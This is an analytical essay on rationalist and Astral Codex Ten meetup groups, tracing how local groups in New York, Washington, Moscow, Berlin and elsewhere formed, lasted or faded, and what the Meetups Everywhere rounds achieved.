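In *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017), Sarah Constantin questioned combining a community with projects aimed at the outside world. She argued that the rationalists of Berkeley had built a valuable, supportive home for people who did not fit in elsewhere, but were bad at such projects. She thought the two goals called for opposite rules, because a community exists for its members and has to care about including them, while a project has to produce results and must be able to turn people away for incompetence. She wrote that "Tesla Motors and MIT don't have to take you in" and that they would not work if they did.

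She proposed that people look after one another in the community but do their ambitious work in separate, focused teams, recruited for competence from anywhere. She was working on drug development herself, at a company that had nothing to do with rationalists. She thought AI research, among other projects, would be better off independent of the Berkeley scene, because drawing researchers from one social group does not improve the research.

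Constantin also doubted that a close community advances the craft of reasoning. She wrote that having fun discussions with friends is good, but calling it progress is disingenuous. As evidence, she recalled that community members had scored no better than other educated people on a test of cognitive bias. She later corrected this, noting that members who took the 2012 LessWrong survey had done significantly better than the participants in the original studies. She concluded that the community might be more rational than average, though this was not obvious.

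The replies mostly built on Constantin's argument. *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* accused her of treating her most important point as background, namely that a group's real values are whatever it rewards and punishes, and that Berkeley in practice rewarded tolerance of eccentrics. Another rationalist objected that she had probably just not come across the community's valuable outward-facing projects. *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* later took up the same tension in Berkeley and called the two sides the Village and the Mission.

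Examples of successful and failed projects would help to settle this, but few were available. *The Craft and the Community* is a post-mortem of one such attempt, and a commenter complained that it dwelt on outside obstacles and had too little about what work people had done and why that work had failed.

Constantin makes a strong argument against running a laboratory like a dinner party, but it is much weaker against meetups as a place to find colleagues. An organizer can welcome everybody, and two of the guests can still start a company and hire whomever they like. Constantin also welcomed friendships between people who focus on the community and people who focus on projects. The careers Mingyuan had in mind could begin this way, so the two essays are more compatible than they first appear.

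Mingyuan wanted more from meetups, and in *Meetups as Institutions for Intellectual Progress* (2019) she compared them with the lectures and letters through which early twentieth-century physicists built on each other's ideas. She wrote that dozens of groups must have discussed Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", and that none knew what the others had said. She offered $100 for each written account of a meetup, up to one a week per group.

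Bendini, who had organized meetups outside the main hubs, agreed that the usual format accomplished little and had stepped down because of it. Still, Bendini thought most attendees were content with low-effort socializing, and Raemon (2019), in *Meetups*, had the same impression. Some other commenters defended repetition because new people who missed the last discussion keep joining. Others warned that guests speak differently when someone is taking notes for publication.

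The offer of payment may have prompted some meetup write-ups. LessWrong's topic page lists five from November and early December 2019, two of them from a dojo in Kansas City. But three of the five received no comments, and the offer did not get the groups talking to each other. It ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

### Do people want a topic?

According to the wiki's advice to organizers, unfocused social meetups are usually poorly attended, because people find it harder to justify going out just to socialize, while meetups on specific topics are well attended. Most of this advice came from the New York group. It is hard to reconcile with Mingyuan's finding in 2017 that people had mostly wanted to talk.

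The usual explanation is that first meetings differ from regular ones. In *SSC Meetups Everywhere* (2017), Alexander warned that an organized activity at a first meetup would "probably just be annoying" but said that short presentations had worked at later ones. He gave the same advice for first meetups in Astral Codex Ten's spring 2026 announcement. Mingyuan also recommended little structure at the start and more once a group meets regularly. This makes sense because strangers who have read the same blog for years have plenty to say to each other, and by the tenth meeting they have said much of it. Alexander's announcement also gave people a reason to come that regular meetings lack.

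It cannot be the whole explanation, however, since existing groups hosted about a fifth of the 2017 meetups. A better explanation, from the couple behind the five-hours-a-week guide, is that a topic reassures people at home that others will be there and that they will have something in common. When the couple polled people at their regular meetups, most said that they came to make friends and that topics mattered little. Yet when the couple advertised a plain social gathering, people did not come.

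The wiki was describing what attracts people to meetups, and Mingyuan was describing what they did there, so both can be right. This fits well with Maia's practice of announcing a topic, starting it late, and letting people abandon it. A topic does not guarantee attendance. Skyler has run two meetups that nobody attended, including a reading of a rationalist version of *Hamlet*.

In a survey that Mingyuan ran in 2019, many people were dissatisfied that their meetups offered only unstructured socializing. Bendini may still be right that most attendees are content without a topic, since people who answer surveys about meetups probably expect more of them than the average guest. All this evidence comes from organizers' impressions and the answers of people who volunteered to respond. A group could learn more by alternating advertised topics with plain socials for a few months and comparing attendance.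 It would have to announce every meetup equally early, because Maia found that meetups announced late had very low attendance.

### Do meetups improve reasoning?

When Sotala published his guide, a commenter asked whether anyone had tested how meetups affect people's happiness or their ability to achieve their goals. Someone replied that the closest thing was the community's surveys.

*Practical Benefits of Rationality*, a 2013 analysis by Dan for CFAR, covered about 1,400 survey responses, including some 150 from people who regularly attended LessWrong meetups. Of these regulars, 35% chose the most positive answer available, that their lives were much better because of their contact with the rationality community, compared with 15% of all respondents. But regulars also tended to have LessWrong friends and to have attended CFAR workshops. After Dan controlled for these and other differences,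 the link with meetups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Respondents also reported how often they found a new technique that helped them be more rational, productive or happy, or get on better with others. After the same kind of adjustment, regular attendees found one every 151 days, compared with 146 days for respondents overall, so meetups made no detectable difference. The figure was 85 days for people who constantly spent time with LessWrong friends and 95 for those who had attended a full CFAR workshop.

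This result is weaker evidence against meetups than it seems, because if people make friends at meetups and then learn from them, adjusting for friendship removes part of the meetups' effect. But people who like trying new things may also be more likely to make such friends. Dan acknowledged that this kind of survey could not separate cause from effect. The groups that acquired more techniques had also tried more of them, and their attempts succeeded no more often than other people's. Acquiring a technique, such as one for getting to work on time, also doesn't show that someone reasons better.

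The 2012 survey, which Constantin cited in her correction, did test reasoning. Among the third of respondents most involved in LessWrong, 58% answered one logic puzzle correctly, compared with 31% of the least involved third. Adjusting for intelligence barely narrowed the gap. But meetup attendance was only one of five components of the involvement measure, which also included reading Yudkowsky's essays and posting on the site. People already good at such puzzles may also have been more drawn to LessWrong.

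Commenters on Dan's analysis suggested giving respondents a code to re-enter each year, so that researchers could follow the same people over time. If the survey included reasoning questions, this would show whether people's reasoning improves after they start attending meetups, though researchers would still need to compare them with similar readers who never go. The announcement of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) shows that the question was still open. Its author, who uses the results to help meetups, was "madly, ravenously curious" about what makes people more rational.

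## How a series of meetups becomes a lasting group

Meetups can keep affecting people's reasoning or social lives only if someone keeps holding them. A useful test of a lasting group is whether it still meets after its first organizer has left.

Organizers' advice on making a group last comes down to four conditions: a core of regulars who come whatever the topic is, more than one person able to run the group, a fixed schedule, and ties outside the meetups, such as friendships, trips or shared homes. Mingyuan's interviews in 2018 pointed to two of these, the second organizer and the time spent together elsewhere. But any group that has met for ten years will have regulars and friendships simply because it has met for that long. Groups that lacked one of the conditions and survived, or had all four and closed, are more informative about what makes a group last.

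### New York, 2009 to 2011

The New York group's first organizer, Jasen Murray, left early on, in April 2010, to run a visiting fellows program at the Singularity Institute. Will Ryan, who posted on LessWrong as Cosmos, took over. According to the LessWrong Wiki, meetups then became weekly and moved from a public diner to a private home, away from loud crowds and waiters. Discussions now had to address a specific problem instead of general theory. The group also banned extended talk about artificial general intelligence for a time, so an interest in AI is very unlikely to have held it together that year.

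In June members began holding "strategy sessions" for anyone who wanted help with their life, and Ryan started hugging people, which caught on. In October he told everyone on the mailing list to reply or be removed. Members then began setting weekly goals and reporting to the group on whether they met them. One member gave public lectures on Yudkowsky's essays, and people started asking for more than one meetup a week.

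Ryan described all this on LessWrong in March 2011, for readers who wanted a group of their own. He wrote that the New York group's secret was that its members were friends. They sang karaoke badly, got lost in the woods and jumped off waterfalls together. Almost all the group's growth had come from members bringing people they knew, and very little from new readers of LessWrong. A listing can attract the first fifteen people, but in New York it apparently brought in few after that.

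Ryan also wrote that groups depend on "heroes", the few volunteers willing to lead while most people just attend. He advised heroes to announce a time and place and let people complain afterwards, because asking everyone for their preferences first leads to prolonged indecision. He said large discussions were fun but rarely changed anyone's mind, while conversations among two or three people, or four at most, produced the useful insights. A handful of members who kept practicing the same thing could later teach it to the rest. One commenter, who ran a similar network of social groups founded in San Diego in the late 1990s, said it had gone quiet for lack of heroes, though one was enough to revive an area.

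Ryan also hoped that many members, who were already clustering in certain parts of the city, would move into shared housing. He advised readers who had to move anyway to choose a place with more rationalists, and argued for New York, citing its subway.

Ryan's largest claim was about happiness. He had not believed that life could be so much fun, and he reported that members' own ratings of their fun and happiness had begun to rise radically in the autumn of 2010. This was also when he removed the people who did not answer his email. Removing the least interested people raises a group's average enthusiasm even if nobody becomes happier. The ratings also came from people who had chosen to stay, and the organizer who reported them loved the group.

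Still, some members quite likely became happier. Ryan described years of loneliness before he found the group, and he cited a summary of research in which social life was one of the few things correlated with happiness. By that argument, a good choir should make its members just as happy. Ryan answered that members of the group trusted each other's reasoning, so one person's discovery about exercise or therapy spread quickly to everyone else. He gave no evidence that such discoveries spread faster than they would among other friends.

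### The "cult alert"

Ryan had mentioned in passing that several members had broken off old relationships and some had started new ones within the group. A commenter wrote, "Cult alert," and somebody asked whether people should worry if their partner was thinking of going to a LessWrong meetup.

Yudkowsky replied that New York had apparently proved that "rationality done right makes you a more attractive mate". He imagined someone whose partner responds to every clumsy remark with an accusation. This person joins a group where single people apologize for overreacting and everyone understands that the years already put into a relationship are no reason to stay in it. He thought the outcome was obvious. He added that he was sick of people yelling "Cult!" whenever rationalists tried to coordinate as well as a model railroad club.

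The point about model railroads is fair, but the new couples prove much less than Yudkowsky thought. Another commenter observed that members of any close-knit group will pair off, however trivial the thing they have in common. Someone who had seen cult psychology at first hand, and did not think this was a case of it, offered a more ordinary explanation, which was that changing people's minds changes the basis of their relationships, and some relationships don't survive that.

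Nobody compared the number of break-ups with the number among other New Yorkers of the same age. A better sign of a cult than break-ups would be members losing touch with everyone outside it. Ryan instead described a group that grew through outside friends and whose members became more sociable with other people too. His account is somewhat reassuring, though he was not a neutral witness.

### New York since 2012

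By the time Ryan wrote, the group was outgrowing the home it met in. It planned to split into three weekly groups, one for outreach at Columbia University, one for self-development, and one for discussions and games. In the summer of 2012, Tom McCabe, who had recently moved to the city, announced a further expansion in *New York Less Wrong*. The group had just hosted a "megameetup", a gathering that brings in people from other cities. McCabe added Saturday meetups and monthly parties. July's events included a pool party, a camping trip, and an afternoon of Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they go, followed by dancing.

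McCabe was already planning for a group larger than Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 people that one person can supposedly know well. In a group of ten, he wrote, leadership is mostly about whose apartment is most comfortable, but in a group of a thousand it becomes something people fight over. He suggested a private wiki with members' faces, membership dues and legal incorporation, and warned that some of his ideas were probably bad. A reader from elsewhere understood that he was trying to build a community but had "no idea why". People replied that communities are nice, and that good habits are easier to keep up among others who share them.

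The weekly meetups never came close to needing any of this. In November 2017 they drew 7 to 15 people, according to the LessWrong Wiki, no more than had come on Hanson's evening in 2009. The split into specialized groups also seems to have lapsed, because by then there was one main meeting, on Tuesdays. In early 2018 its subjects included decision theory and the replication crisis in psychology, and members once built a dragon out of wire.

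The Tuesday meetups have continued, along with dinners, weekend walks and climbing days. The group's LessWrong page, Overcoming Bias New York City, lists three organizers, none of whom appears in the accounts of 2011 and 2012. According to the page, they usually forget to post their schedule there. The newest event listed is from May 2023, so a visitor who skipped the introduction would think the group had stopped meeting. A separate New York City Astral Codex Ten Meetup meets monthly to discuss Alexander's blog. The notice for the spring 2026 round, *Manhattan USA ACX Spring Schelling 2026* (2026), still directed people to a mailing list called "overcomingbiasnyc", named after the blog whose readers Hanson had brought together seventeen years before.

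### The Secular Solstice and the megameetups

The New York group's most successful invention was a holiday called the Secular Solstice, an evening in December when people sing about humanity's distant past and the future they hope for. It is an attempt to match religious winter festivals "without relaxing our dedication for the truth", as *2023 East Coast Rationalist Megameetup* (2023) puts it. Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong developer who posts as Raemon, started it in New York in 2011.

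In July 2013, after returning from a megameetup in Boston, members of the Washington group considered starting rituals like the ones Arnold had run in 2011 and 2012. The discussion appears in an attendance log that grew out of a suggestion in Lin's *Proposal* (2012). Many cities around the world now hold a Solstice.

The New York Solstice continued after Arnold moved to California. By 2017 it drew hundreds of people a year from other cities, while an ordinary Tuesday meetup drew a dozen. Churches see the same pattern at Christmas. A yearly date is easier to keep than a weekly one, and it gives people who have moved away or stopped coming a reason to return.

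The East Coast Rationalist Megameetup takes place around the Solstice. In 2024 both were at the same Brooklyn hotel, according to *2024 NYC Secular Solstice and Megameetup* (2024). The next year's announcement, *2025 NYC Secular Solstice and East Coast Rationalist Megameetup* (2025), described a long weekend of reasoning games and short talks for around a hundred people in hotel conference rooms, with beds for those from out of town. Some would have attended meetups for years, and others would be meeting rationalists in person for the first time. A newcomer from a town with no group can meet around a hundred people in one weekend, but must buy a ticket and usually travel.

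### Washington's headcounts

Washington has better attendance data than New York. When Philip Lin suggested recording who came to each meetup, other members objected to putting names on a mailing list that anyone on the internet could read. They considered using random numbers instead, or colored blocks, or a bag of paper slips on which each person would draw a private symbol. In the end they recorded only how many people came. This protected people's privacy, but the log can't show whether the same people came each week, so it doesn't directly measure the core of regulars.

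Lin and three others posted 50 headcounts, ranging from 3 to 15 people, between 13 January 2013 and 2 February 2014. Average attendance was 6.8 through June 2013 and 10 after that. The group met nearly every week, often in the courtyard of a public art gallery, and the log mentions only one cancellation.

The topic seems to have mattered little. Two October meetups on jobs, projects and goals drew 3 and 5 people, and neither group got to the topic. Robin Hanson was a guest speaker twice, and 14 people came to hear him on prediction markets and brain emulation. But 15 came on 29 December, when members played the prisoner's dilemma for cupcakes. Members were also bringing in their friends, as Ryan had found in New York. Of the 11 people who came on 28 July, four were newcomers whom a regular had invited.

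Members also spent time together outside the official hours. A role-playing group met before the meetup, and people often went to dinner afterwards. Other shared activities could lower attendance at the meetup itself. Only 4 people came on the weekend of the Boston megameetup, 6 came after a camping trip that had tired out much of the group, and 6 came the day after a well-attended programming session. An organizer who looked only at attendance would have worried during weeks when members were seeing the most of each other.

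The headcounts moved to a separate document in February 2014. In March 2019 a spammer posted in the old thread, and one of the people who had helped keep the log banned them within four minutes, so somebody was evidently still looking after the mailing list. That autumn a reader commented on *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* that Washington's meetup had spun off gaming events, museum visits and short hikes, though it is unclear whether this was the same group.

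### Small groups in Sofia and Bengaluru

Sofia's group, which has always been smaller than Washington's, began with a single meetup in Alexander's 2021 round. A year later it was holding one "Serious Meetup" a month, on a book, story or blog post, as well as occasional dinners, walks and films. In *Meetups Everywhere 2022* the organizer, Anastasia, reported 6 to 8 people at a time out of a pool of 13. That is about half the pool, a high proportion compared with larger groups. The group invited people to its online chat only after they had attended in person.

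By late 2024 someone else was announcing the meetups (Bensen, 2024, *Sofia ACX December 2024 Meetup*). The group was still choosing a new text each month in September 2025, when it read sample chapters of *Cooking for Geeks* (*Sofia ACX September 2025 Meetup*, 2025), and LessWrong listed another meetup for September 2026. So the Sofia group has lasted five years and changed organizers with hardly more than a dozen people.

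Attendance may have slipped a little. The newer announcements give it as 4 to 8, but organizers reuse that text from month to month, and one version seems to date from October 2023, so the figure is not a fresh count. In the same text, the organizers also reassure readers that everyone worries they are not serious enough about the blog to join.

The Bengaluru group also gets by with very little. In 2022, after four years of monthly meetups, it called itself the longest active group in Asia. It met in a café on Church Street that year and was using the same café in early 2026. Its organizer had been trying to meet every three weeks, and opened *Bengaluru—LW/ACX Meetup—Feb 2026* (2026) by admitting failure and promising to keep trying. By then the place and format were so settled that missing the schedule did no obvious harm.

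### Berlin rents a hostel for a weekend

Berlin is at the other end of the scale. In *ACX Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, Milli (2026) expected 25 to 50 people at the city's spring meetup in a park, as in previous years. A different person hosted Berlin's meetup in the 2022 round. Mingyuan had also found in 2018 that different people ran the city's different kinds of events, so Berlin more than meets the condition of having a second organizer.

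The LessWrong Community Weekend is Berlin's counterpart to New York's megameetup, but it is much bigger. The thirteenth, on 11 to 14 September 2026, was to bring more than 250 people to a youth hostel by the Wannsee, a lake on the edge of the city. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026* (2026) listed regular tickets at €225 to €275, including bed and meals. People have to apply, so it is not strictly a meetup. If the organizers have never skipped a year, the first was in 2014.

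The organizers are unpaid, have no marketing budget, and leave the program to the guests. In 2025 they put up 12 wall-sized planners on Friday afternoon and expected attendees to fill them with more than 100 workshops, talks and activities by Saturday morning, according to *LessWrong Community Weekend 2025* (2025). This limits the volunteers' work to admitting, housing and feeding people, which is still a lot of work for 250 guests. Tickets pay for the hostel, which the organizers hand back at noon on Monday.

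### Moscow rents a basement all year

The Moscow group grew from 8–10 people per meetup in early 2013 to 30–40 by mid-2014, partly because Slava Matyukhin could offer space at Yandex, the internet company where he worked. At the end of 2014 some key members left amid what he called drama, and the group's first attempt at a workshop fell through. In September 2015 Matyukhin and a friend opened Kocherga, a permanent venue with four rooms in a semi-basement. The name means "fireplace poker" and refers to the one Ludwig Wittgenstein is supposed to have brandished at Karl Popper.

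Kocherga was an "anticafé", where visitors pay for their time and get the coffee, cookies and events for nothing. By the summer of 2018 it hosted 40 to 50 events a month and about 1,000 visits, as Matyukhin reported in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018). One week's program included a maths seminar, a practice session in questioning people's beliefs, and a talk on the Great Depression. More than 150 people had taken its paid reasoning courses. People kept telling Matyukhin to attract a wider public with art and music, and he kept refusing, because he feared ending up with an ordinary anticafé full of students playing video games. (He did eventually buy two PlayStations.)

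Kocherga never reliably covered its costs, which were about $8,700 a month, including $3,500 for rent. It took in between $6,000 and $9,000. Anticafés competed for premises with ordinary cafés, which could earn $10 an hour from each customer, compared with $2 to $2.50 for an anticafé. Matyukhin had covered the losses with a stock bonus of between $50,000 and $100,000, which was nearly gone. He thought Kocherga might break even within months, but he had thought the same in each of the previous two years and no longer trusted his forecasts.

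In April 2019 he received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, as listed in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decision* (2019). At his reported losses of $1,000 to $3,000 a month, the grant would have lasted between a year and a half and four years. Kocherga also had a good source of new visitors as the Moscow pickup point for a Russian edition of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel about a scientifically minded Harry Potter. It gave out about 5,000 copies to 3,000 people. Each set came with a leaflet about the venue, reproduced in *Kocherga’s leaflet*.

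When the pandemic came, Kocherga closed its rooms and continued online for two years, until Matyukhin left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Matyukhin wrote, apparently in 2024 or 2025, that the project had been "mostly dead since then". He had recently shut down the last chats and archived the website.

Kocherga had met all four conditions. It had regulars, a weekly meetup that ran without Matyukhin's help, and visitors who found partners and jobs through it. Matyukhin had been careful to hand events over to others. He led the reasoning practice for two years and then passed it to someone else, and another regular had taken over the weekly communication training. In 2018 he wrote that the community had a "high bus factor", meaning that a lot of people would have to be hit by a bus before the community stopped. He was right about the events, but the business was legally his alone, he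 was liable for all its debts, and nobody seems to have replaced him when he left. A war and a pandemic might have closed any venue in Moscow, but a group that met in a park would have had no lease to give up and no company for someone else to take over.

### Do group houses make communities strong?

A group house, a shared home of community members that often hosts events, is a cheaper way to help a group last. When Alexander toured American meetups in the autumn of 2019, he noticed much more community in cities with rationalist group houses than in other cities with equally good meetups. Many meetups felt superficial to him, with people talking about their jobs and favorite posts and then going home. He called group houses "important community nuclei" in *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective*.

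He may have partly reversed cause and effect. People seldom sign a lease with strangers, so a group house usually starts with people who are already friends. New York's members had been meeting for almost two years when Ryan wrote that they hoped to live together. A city's size and rents could also explain why it has both a group house and a community. One of Alexander's commenters said that well-off people prefer their own homes and poorer people struggle to finance a shared one, so group houses do best where rents are so high that even the well-off share. Alexander wondered whether only places like the Bay Area and Seattle had enough interested people.

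Some evidence also supports his reading. In one city that had lost its main group house, people told him about all the great things they could no longer do. Most of the city's LessWrong readers presumably still lived there, so losing the house probably did some damage, unless it had closed because the residents were already drifting apart. The New York group moved from a diner to a private home in April 2010, just before its best year, but Ryan changed several other things at the same time.

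Most likely, friends start a house, which makes it much easier for them to see each other and host newcomers. Alexander gave no figures for this and had deliberately visited the biggest meetups. A log like Washington's, kept in a city before and after its group house closed, would be far better evidence than a traveler's impressions. He was also writing about how close a community is, not whether it survives, and the groups in Sofia and Bengaluru have kept going for years with only a park and a café.

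The same commenter suggested coffee shops or coworking spaces for cities where group houses were impractical. Kocherga had been trying roughly that since 2015, and its accounts show how difficult it was to earn the rent from guests. The residents of a group house would pay rent anyway, so hosting twenty guests for an evening just means buying some snacks and staying up late.

### Groups that shrank or stopped

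Most groups that end leave only an old date on a wiki page. The few that explain why suggest that running out of organizers is a common cause. Brisbane and Perth evidently still had readers, but their groups met rarely. In 2022 Brisbane's organizer recalled that the group had met monthly years ago and now met only for Alexander's meetup rounds. Perth's organizer ran one meetup a year and added, "if someone else wants to take over please do".

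Moscow also had an effective altruism group, which failed for a different reason. It had several organizers, a core team of five or six people formed in 2016, but they could not agree on its purpose. Some considered AI safety the only cause that mattered and wanted to study mathematics and eventually work abroad, while others preferred local causes. The introductory talks went stale, and according to Matyukhin the team fizzled out for lack of time, shared vision and organizational capacity. Several attempts to revive it had failed by 2018.

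A predictable schedule seems to matter more than frequent meetings. One of Alexander's commenters said that their local group had quickly grown larger and friendlier when it went from one meetup a week to two, and that half a dozen people had remarked on it. Another replied that nearly every club he had joined met once a week, and that consistency was the better aim. The groups in *Meetups Everywhere 2022* support him. Ottawa met every Friday. Cologne met at the same house at five o'clock on the second Saturday of each month, so anyone who had been once knew when to come back. Paris met every three months and drew around 20 people.

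A group can restart after a long break. Readers in Cape Town had met before the pandemic and then stopped. In September 2022 they were getting "back in the swing of things" over lunch at a coffee shop, and had already set a date for the next meetup.

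## Meetups Everywhere, from 2017 to 2026

Meetups Everywhere, Alexander's periodic drive to advertise local meetups, began in 2017 and has run twice a year for most of the time since the pandemic. Alexander asks on his blog for volunteers to organize meetups, each chooses a place and time, and about a week later he lists them all in one post. The post reaches everyone who reads the blog, including people who have never looked for a group, while LessWrong's year-round map reaches only those who think to check it. Brisbane's group had more or less stopped meeting on its own, but its members still came when Alexander advertised a meetup.

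In *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, Alexander writes that many readers are vaguely interested in meetups but don't try one until he makes a big deal of it, and that some then find they love them and start going regularly. The records of the rounds support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is thinner and mostly dates from before 2020.

### Schelling points

A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without discussing it, because each expects the others to expect it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who described the idea in 1960, asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Noon's only advantage over eleven o'clock is that the stranger is likely to think of it too.

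Occasional readers of a blog have a similar problem. A weekly group meets 52 times a year, and they have no reason to expect other occasional readers at any particular meeting. A round singles out one evening in each city. Skyler advises anyone who goes to only one meetup a year to make it the autumn one, and calls the spring events "Schellings". Organizers choose their own dates from a window of several weeks, so cities don't all meet on the same day, but locals only need to agree on a date for their own city.

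Alexander's list of interested readers showed none in Seoul. One reader there commented on Slate Star Codex's *Meetups Everywhere 2019* (2019) that they were interested but had never had a reason to say so, because the list showed no one to talk to. They offered to host a meetup at a tea shop near Gangnam station, and attendance in Seoul was later reported as four.

The organizer is a Schelling point too. *SSC Meetups Everywhere* warned hosts that nothing gets done unless it is obvious who has to do it, and that for now they were the ones who had to. But in 2026 Alexander wrote that guests defer to whoever ran the first meetup because they are afraid of intruding, so a volunteer who wanted to host only once may unintentionally prevent a second meetup. He suggests banging on something loudly and asking whether anyone wants to become the regular organizer.

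He also recommends scheduling the next meetup before everyone goes home. In 2017 he wrote that this was "ten times easier" than arranging it later by email. He had softened this to "much easier" by 2018 and "easier" by 2021.

### The Harry Potter parties of 2015

Two years before Alexander's first round, readers of Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* organized a similar set of gatherings. The novel had appeared in installments over five years, and fans arranged parties for the last chapter, due on 14 March 2015. The *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality International Wrap Party Organisers Handbook*, written for dozens of hosts in different countries, set a "schelling time" of 6 p.m. local time that day, though hosts could choose another. Hosts put their parties on a shared map and announced them in a Facebook group.

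The handbook also warned against waiting for somebody else to act. It advised readers who saw only their own dot on the map to announce a visit to a coffee shop and take a book. Its author had put off going to local events for nine months, not knowing the people or the venue, and called the delay one of their biggest regrets. If the guests got on well, the handbook advised the host to suggest another meetup a month later and perhaps start a LessWrong discussion group.

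It is unclear whether Alexander had the parties in mind in 2017, but the method is nearly the same. The main difference is that a blogger can announce a new round whenever he likes, rather than only once, when a novel ends.

### The first round, spring 2017

Alexander's reader survey had asked people whether they wanted a meetup in their city. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetup* listed the 69 cities where at least ten people had said yes. About 2,300 people had said yes in those cities, from 195 in New York to 10 in Warsaw. Alexander predicted that only a quarter would attend, and told organizers in the 33 cities with fewer than 20 interested readers to be prepared for one or two guests.

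He required volunteers to give an exact address, date and time, because he could not announce "a meeting in Chicago at Bob's house" and expect people to come. He also asked them not to post something vague and wait for others to suggest a better date. This spared each city the long discussion of everyone's preferences that Will Ryan had warned about in New York.

Interest was highest, relative to population, in university towns. A commenter on the 2019 announcement divided the survey numbers by the population of each metropolitan area and got 7.4 interested readers per 100,000 people in Oxford, 6.7 in Cambridge, England, and 6.2 in Ann Arbor, Michigan. New York had 1.0 and Paris 0.2. Ann Arbor also had more interested readers than Paris in total, 23 to 20.

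The published list gave its total as 62 cities, though it contained 64 and an online meeting. Mingyuan then collected reports from organizers. In *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* she counted meetups in 65 cities in 16 countries between 4 April and 20 May, including five not among the original 69. That total may be slightly too high, because a few meetups had not happened yet when she wrote.

She had data from 43 of them. Attendance ranged from 3 to about 50, with a mean of 16.7, so these meetups drew roughly 720 people in total. Turnout averaged about half the number who had expressed interest, twice what Alexander had predicted, though it varied from 12% to 100%.

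Mingyuan suspected that the missing third had been less successful. Even if those 22 meetups had each drawn only the predicted quarter, average turnout would still have been about 40%. Some guests had never taken the survey, and some did not read the blog and had come with friends, so the turnout figures do not mean that half of the interested people came. The survey was still useful for predicting the size of a meetup.

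Oddly, Alexander was still telling organizers in 2019 that about a quarter of interested people usually attend. Turnout may have fallen, or he may have reused his old instructions. A commenter pointed out that the list of interested readers was two years old by then.

### What was left a year later

Of the 43 organizers who reported in 2017, 25 had at least tentative plans for another meetup. Almost all said their guests wanted one, but few had settled the details.

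The next year's list, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2018* (2018), announced meetups in 85 cities and on one ship, across 25 countries, but it listed 87 cities. The ship was the USS *Iowa*, a museum battleship in the port of Los Angeles. Of the 64 cities on the 2017 list, 56 appeared again, if Fullerton and Irvine, both in Orange County, count as one place. The eight that dropped out included Dallas, Minneapolis and Warsaw. At least twelve cities had the same contact person in both years.

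This is a good result, but it shows only that someone in each city volunteered again. A city could appear on both lists even if no one there met in between.

The Los Angeles group certainly did meet in between. Most of its core members had left around the end of 2015, and for a long time afterward almost no one attended. According to *One-Year Anniversary Retrospective*, the organizer restarted the group when Alexander announced a round, almost certainly the first, and 22 to 24 people came. Some were new, but many were former members. The group then met for 52 weeks in a row. In 2019 it was still meeting every Wednesday in the same wine bar from the 2017 list.

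Northampton, Massachusetts, joined Meetups Everywhere in 2018, and its first meetup drew 12 people. A year later about six came to a typical meetup, and the organizer reported that all but a couple of the original twelve attended only occasionally. So most of the group's few regulars had joined after the 2018 round. The group was still meeting in 2026, usually with four to six people.

### The tour of 2019

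For the third round, in autumn 2019, Alexander went to the meetups himself. He chose twelve "especially promising" American cities and planned to visit them in three weeks, starting in Boston on 20 September and ending in Orange County on 11 October. A few effective altruists who hoped to recruit people came along.

He found it exhausting, and met a great many people for about three minutes each. The Philadelphia meetup served miniature cheesesteaks in a room like a Roman temple. In Fairbanks, Alaska, someone who had never read the blog came to get an autograph for his brother. The Boston organizers ran a prediction market on attendance, and its forecast was off by a factor of two.

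Alexander found that tables and chairs ruin a large meetup, because people sit down and talk only to the three or four nearest to them. He began sending everyone from the picnic tables into the open park, where they moved around until they found a conversation they liked.

Volunteers planned 111 meetups that autumn, and 81 organizers confirmed that theirs took place. Alexander did not know what happened to the other 30. The confirmed meetups drew 1,476 people, according to *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective*.

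Boston had 140 guests, New York 120 and Berkeley 105, together a quarter of the total. The other 78 meetups averaged about 14 people each, but a typical meetup had fewer than ten. About 20 had five people or fewer, and another 30 had between five and ten. Montreal reported no attendees and Medellín reported one, a man who had brought a book and enjoyed himself. Another local reader got in touch a couple of weeks later.

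Alexander also calculated that attendance averaged 2.3 times the groups' usual numbers, with 6.1 times in the cities on his tour and 1.6 times elsewhere. These figures are rough, since many organizers had only a vague idea of their usual attendance and some cities had no group to compare with.

The 1.6 figure is the better estimate of a blog post's effect when its author doesn't visit. The 6.1 figure reflects more than his presence, because he had picked promising cities and planned to announce their meetups separately. But a difference that large suggests many people came mainly to see him.

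### How many newcomers come back?

In 2017, some established groups gained up to 20 newcomers from the announcement, while others gained none. Two of these groups recorded how many newcomers returned, and at best 17% came to the following meeting.

Two groups are far too few for a reliable rate, and attendance at the next meeting doesn't show whether someone came to later ones. Still, three or four extra people would make a real difference to a group of seven.

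In 2019 Alexander asked about mailing lists instead. Organizers reported that 339 people had signed up. At the 40 meetups with usable data, new sign-ups averaged 77% of the group's regular attendance, with averages of 170% on the tour and 58% elsewhere. Alexander thought this was implausibly large as a measure of growth, since he did not know how many of these people would ever return.

By these averages, a group that normally has ten people would have drawn about 16 during the round if it was not on Alexander's tour, and would have added about six names to its list, roughly one for each extra guest. On the tour, it would have drawn about 61 people and added 17 names, or one for every three extra guests. People who came to see Alexander may have cared less about the local group, but the averages come from different sets of meetups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

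If 17% of those who signed up returned, the first group would gain one person and the second about three. People who leave an email address are probably more likely to return than other newcomers, so the actual gains may have been larger, but they would still be far smaller than the number of people who attended that night.

Mingyuan suggested some reasons newcomers might not stay. In the 2017 reader survey, half of Alexander's readers said they did not identify with LessWrong. One organizer worried that rationalists who already knew each other would dominate the conversation and put off people who had come only to discuss the blog. Another feared that frequent meetups would attract mainly hardcore fans, who would form a circle that was harder for others to join. An annual event would draw a more varied crowd but give people fewer chances to become friends.

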